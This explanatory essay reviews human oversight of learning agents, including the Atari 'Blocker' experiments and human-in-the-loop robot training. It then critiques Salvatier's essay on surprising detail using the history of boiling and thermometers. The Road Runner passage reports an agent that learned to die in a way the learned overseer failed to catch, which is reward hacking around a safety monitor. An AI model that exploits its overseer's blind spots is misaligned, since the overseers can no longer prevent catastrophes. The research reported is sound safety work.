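- The person might have to watch for a very long time before the classifier had enough examples.
- Some dangers have to be seen early. A slow car can brake at the last second, but with a fast one the person must react well before the crash.
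- The classifier must never miss a catastrophe, although the situations it has to judge keep changing as the agent learns.

### What happened with real overseers

Later in 2017, Stuhlmüller and Evans tried the idea with real people, without Salvatier or Abel. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme that builds on the earlier paper and does not depend on a particular learning algorithm. William Saunders and Girish Sastry oversaw agents learning three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

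The team chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight, but under oversight they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker, trained on one kind of agent, also worked perfectly on others, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

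Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and score more points there than on the second. The agent could therefore gain reward by finding deaths that the Blocker did not recognise. After 16 million frames it learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote, which the Blocker failed to catch. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data, which reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. The third difficulty was therefore real, and worse than the 2017 paper had suggested, because the agent's search for reward can lead it to the cases the classifier gets wrong.

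Saunders and colleagues also showed why blocking has to continue after training. Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were never blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network gradually forgot what it had learned about the danger and had to relearn it.

The biggest obstacle turned out to be the amount of human time required. This is the time needed to judge one frame, multiplied by the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs and the number of frames per example. In Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or about four and a half hours. Safer agents take longer to oversee because they provide fewer examples for the Blocker to learn from. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempts one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of watching.

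The team deliberately chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment, so the experiment did not test cases where the overseer must see danger early.

### Human intervention on robots

Recent work has moved from games to robot arms, and mostly no longer treats the learner as a black box. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a person take over the controls whenever a robot got into trouble. Within one to two and a half hours, the robot learned to do tasks such as fitting memory cards into a motherboard almost perfectly. The system added the person's corrections directly to its training data, which works only with an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions it did not choose. The system is therefore not agent-agnostic.

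*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) kept part of the older idea. It froze a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations and trained a small second network to add corrections to its actions, while a person stood by to override those corrections or stop the robot. In an hour of practice at inserting plugs into sockets, the robot triggered 15 emergency stops without a person and 2 with one. The method needs no access to the frozen policy's internals and worked with two quite different policies. It is only partly agent-agnostic, though, because the second network learns with a specific off-policy algorithm.

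The 2017 theory assumes a person whose judgements are accurate to within β and who checks every action before it happens. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight participants as they supervised a simulated robot through three tasks. They stepped in when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action, and their corrections were often poor.

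Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treated interventions as hints about what to explore. Their method gives the learner a bonus for the actions a person supplies, and the bonus matters less as the person steps in less often. On real robots this raised success rates by 10–50% over rival methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The method works with a range of off-policy algorithms but has to change how they estimate value, so it is not agent-agnostic in the 2017 sense. The finding about people matters for any scheme that relies on blocking, because someone who reacts only after progress has stalled can rescue a stuck robot but will often be too late to stop a single disastrous action.

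## What does "Reality has a surprising amount of detail" argue, and is it right?

Salvatier posted the essay on his blog on 13 May 2017, the same year as the paper on guiding learning agents. It is informal and draws on carpentry, kitchen physics and rockets to explain why capable people get stuck on a problem without realising it. Salvatier (2017), in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, argues roughly as follows:

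1. Tasks that look simple contain many small details, and a lot of them have material consequences.
2. Some of these details decide whether the task succeeds, and a harder or newer task has more of them.
3. People can't see an important detail until they have noticed it. Once they have, it soon feels so obvious that they stop seeing it.
4. They therefore find it hard to imagine that they are missing anything, and even the best people in a field can be stuck with the evidence in front of them.
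5. The way out is to look for details one would not normally notice.

### The basement stairs

Salvatier spent much of his teens helping his father work on the family's buildings. A basement staircase is little more than two long boards running diagonally up from the floor, with steps between them on brackets. But the builder must cut the ends of the boards at the right angle, and no board is perfectly straight because lumber warps as it dries. Level brackets can twist as the screws go in. Drilling guide holes first prevents this, but a builder who forgets has to move the bracket an inch or so, because a new screw will follow the old hole.

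This is good evidence that a simple-looking job has many details that matter, but weak evidence that they are hard to see. A beginner will find most of them by the end of the day, because the bracket tilts or someone steps on the end of a screw.

Salvatier draws more from an argument with his father about where to cut the boards. Salvatier wanted to calculate the angle with trigonometry. Stairs that climb 8 feet over a run of 10, for instance, need boards at arctan(8/10), or about 39 degrees. His father wanted to trace the line, which, unlike a calculation, accounts for the real shape of the wood. Salvatier later decided that his father was probably right about the calculation, but that a diagram would have helped, because tracing has a difficulty his father had missed. He leaves the reader to work out what it was. Presumably, the square end of an uncut board keeps it from lying where the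 finished one will.

A mathematics teacher called Andy offered a solution in the discussion of *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. He would stand a short, square-ended offcut upright on the floor beside the long board, use it to mark a line parallel to the floor, and copy that line to where the cut belongs.

Father and son were looking at the same board, and each had noticed something real that the other had missed. They stayed annoyed with each other for three hours. This is only one family's story, but it makes it plausible that sensible people can disagree because they notice different details.

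### Checking the physics

Salvatier asks the reader to heat a pot of water and decide when it boils. Small bubbles gather on the metal while the water is still cool enough to touch, then the water hisses and larger bubbles appear in patches, and finally the whole surface churns. Scientists once had trouble deciding when water boils, too. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, describes a thermometer from the 1750s by King George III's instrument-maker with two boiling points on its scale, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently".

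Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, repeated several of the old experiments, and his results support most of what Salvatier says. Water does boil at a higher temperature in glass than in metal. In the 1810s, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported 101.2°C for glass and 100°C for metal, and Chang easily found differences of about 3°C between vessels. Salvatier is also right that treating the glass with sulphuric acid raises the boiling temperature further. François Marcet got above 105°C that way in 1842.

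The cause is surface tension, which squeezes a bubble shut. A bubble survives only if the vapour pressure inside it exceeds the outside pressure by at least 2σ/r, where σ is the surface tension and r is the bubble's radius. The required pressure becomes infinite as r shrinks to zero, so a bubble needs a space to start in. *Discussion point 3*, a University of Cambridge supplement to Chang's article, explains that tiny pores in the vessel provide that space. By a rough calculation, a bubble that starts from a pore a thousandth of a millimetre in radius needs water at about 120°C. A very smooth surface has few usable pores, and a drop of water suspended in another liquid has none because it touches no solid.

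Salvatier writes that such a drop can reach "at least 300°C" with nothing happening, which is too high. *The superheating race*, another University of Cambridge supplement, reports that Louis Dufour heated drops to 178°C in 1861. In *The Homogeneous Nucleation Limits of Liquids*, the highest figure Avedisian (1985) lists for drops at normal pressure is 280°C. Experimenters have reached 302°C, but they did it by heating a fine wire in water for a thousandth of a second or less.

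"At least" is also wrong, because 300°C is close to the limit to which water can be superheated. Avedisian calculated that a cubic centimetre of water would take about 370 billion years to form a bubble at 297°C, but less than a billionth of a second at 307°C. Salvatier's point would still hold just as well with a figure of 280°C.

He is less convincing about industry. He says industrial boiling requires a packed bed (a vessel filled with loose solid pieces) because superheating, in which a liquid passes its boiling point without boiling, would otherwise make the process inefficient and unpredictable. Chemists do put boiling chips in flasks to prevent superheating. But according to *Surface Engineering for Phase Change Heat Transfer* (2014), water on the surfaces used in industry starts to boil only 6–10°C above its normal boiling point, whereas the theory for perfectly smooth surfaces gives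 about 190–210°C above it. Ordinary roughness prevents extreme superheating even if the engineer doesn't know about it.

Salvatier's best evidence for invisible details is the alcohol-filled spirit thermometer, which was in common use before the Genevan physicist Jean-André De Luc exposed its faults. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book about the history of thermometers, reproduces De Luc's figures from 1772. On a scale from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 at the true midpoint of 40, and a spirit thermometer read 33.7. Someone with a single spirit thermometer could use it for years without noticing the error, because the maker had set both ends of the scale correctly.

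De Luc found the error by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the mixture's expected temperature. He needed a prediction to compare with the reading, because looking more closely at the thermometer would not have revealed the error. Even his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton challenged in 1808.

### How often does detail matter?

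Salvatier calls surprising detail a "near universal" property of reality, but his examples can't show this, because he chose each one for its details. To find out how often an overlooked detail ruins a project, someone would have to pick projects without knowing how they turned out and then count the failures. The sample would include projects that succeeded despite an overlooked detail. The essay describes none of these, and people rarely tell stories about them.

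The history of the thermometer provides one. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee, led by Henry Cavendish, to settle the fixed points of the scale. The temperature of boiling water kept varying, and Cavendish and De Luc could not agree on the theory. The committee's main recommendation was to put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. De Luc doubted Cavendish's reasons for trusting steam but proposed that they carry on testing "without dwelling on causes". *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, also from the University of Cambridge, reports that Marcet showed in 1842 that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water was above 105°C. It also reports that around 1880 John Aitken discovered that steam can cool below 100°C without condensing if the air contains no dust.

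The standard had therefore worked for a century partly because air is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. The committee did not know that the standard depended on dust, but this did no harm.

Salvatier could fairly reply that the committee succeeded because it noticed one awkward detail, the unsteady temperature of boiling water, and found a way around it. But then part of the skill is finding an arrangement where most details stop mattering. Chang thinks schools should stop teaching that water always boils at 100°C, yet he also says that science has to set many facts aside to concentrate on current research. The engineers' standard graph of boiling plots the flow of heat against how much hotter the heating surface is than the normal boiling point, and leaves out the temperature of the water.

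Salvatier concedes that for fairly simple things people have been doing for a long time, it is often enough to deal with details as they come up. His claim is about new and difficult work, and his best example is a reusable rocket, which is very light by the time it lands. If its engines can't throttle down until their thrust is equal to its weight or below, it can't hover, so it has to reach zero speed exactly when it touches the ground. Designers who overlooked this would lose the rocket. The example shows that one detail can decide whether a difficult project succeeds, but it doesn't show that more difficult projects have more such details.

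The essay's least supported claim is that people can be stuck even when they are the best in the world at what they do. Salvatier names no such person. His closest example is the physicists who considered alcohol as a standard for thermometers.

### A stormy sea in 280 characters

The writer Venkatesh Rao often cites the essay and calls it great, but he has also presented an argument for the opposite view. In *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, he describes a video of a rough sea beside a rocky coast, generated by code short enough to fit in a tweet. He says there is a decent argument that the video contains no more than 280 characters of information, although the code also uses existing software libraries. If such a detailed scene can be compressed that much, the world may contain less detail than it seems to. Rao answered his title's question "No, but it's kinda complicated,"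 and used the example to introduce his view of two AI launches, OpenAI's video generator Sora and Google's Gemini 1.5.

Salvatier has a good reply, since he had already accepted that the laws of physics are simple and his claim was about how they play out in real materials. The code draws a plausible sea, but a ship's pilot can't use it to find the rocks in any actual bay. A commenter on LessWrong drew the opposite lesson from a similar case, the Mandelbrot set, a shape that shows new structure however far one zooms in. Seeing how short its formula was made the commenter think that people probably can't know everything.

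Rao's example does show a point the essay neglects, that the amount of detail that matters depends on what a person is trying to do. The short program may be enough for the background of a film. Belshaw, in *Curiosity and infinite detail*, quotes a writer who describes the serrations and veins of an elm leaf, then admits that they don't matter much to someone with thousands of leaves to rake.

### Which details should one look for?

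Salvatier recommends noticing the unexpected detail in a flower, or what the seams in a road show about how it was built. He also suggests working out which details matter to a smart person who seems wrong, and noticing which ones change how you think. Only the last suggestion separates useful details from useless ones, and it can't do so in advance. His warning that anyone could be stuck right now has a similar weakness, because it applies equally to every belief a person holds and so doesn't help them decide which to doubt.

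One LessWrong reader said the essay felt important but left them unsure what to do next. A reply, apparently from Salvatier, admitted that he had not been very specific and was still working out what to tell people. He hoped to say more in the coming months, but later commenters regretted that the posts had not continued.

Salvatier's examples suggest better advice than he gives. De Luc found the fault in spirit thermometers by making a prediction and checking it, which is more targeted than Salvatier's advice to look for unfamiliar details. One commenter, drawing on research into deliberate practice, stressed fast feedback that clearly separates successes from failures. Another cited Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which is partly about how much more people learn from others than they discover for themselves. A beginner who can ask a carpenter doesn't need to find out about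 warped boards alone. Salvatier's advice makes most sense for work that nobody has done before.

Salvatier also says he has "mostly fixed" the problem for himself. He gives no evidence for this, not even an example of a mistaken belief that the habit helped him escape. His own argument makes the claim hard to accept, because someone still stuck would feel the same. A LessWrong commenter asked whether believing this might itself be a way of getting stuck again. Outside evidence, such as a record of predictions that improved after he took up the habit, could help settle the question.

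### What readers have made of it

One admirer reposted the essay for the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, as a clear introduction to "crucial considerations". These are facts or arguments that would overturn a plan if the planner took them into account. The admirer argued that small details can multiply or reverse a project's effect. This goes further than the essay's examples, since a warped board makes stairs harder to build but is no reason not to build them.

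A LessWrong commenter compared the essay with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. Raptitude's *The truth is always made of details* (2023) also recommends deliberately trying to see things in finer detail, and a reader there linked to Salvatier's essay as a "classic".

On the community site MetaFilter, most readers who discussed *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2024) recognised their own experience in it. One had recently started a job, felt hopeless at it and took comfort from the idea that fiddly details are normal and become second nature. Another described technical writing, where experts often get a certain look when someone asks them to break their work into smaller steps. That fits Salvatier's claim that familiar details become invisible, although people who didn't recognise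 the experience had less reason to comment.

The user mark k remembered a chief executive who picked seemingly random points in a project and questioned the responsible manager about them. This annoyed some people, but it was a way to catch an oversight without knowing beforehand where to look.
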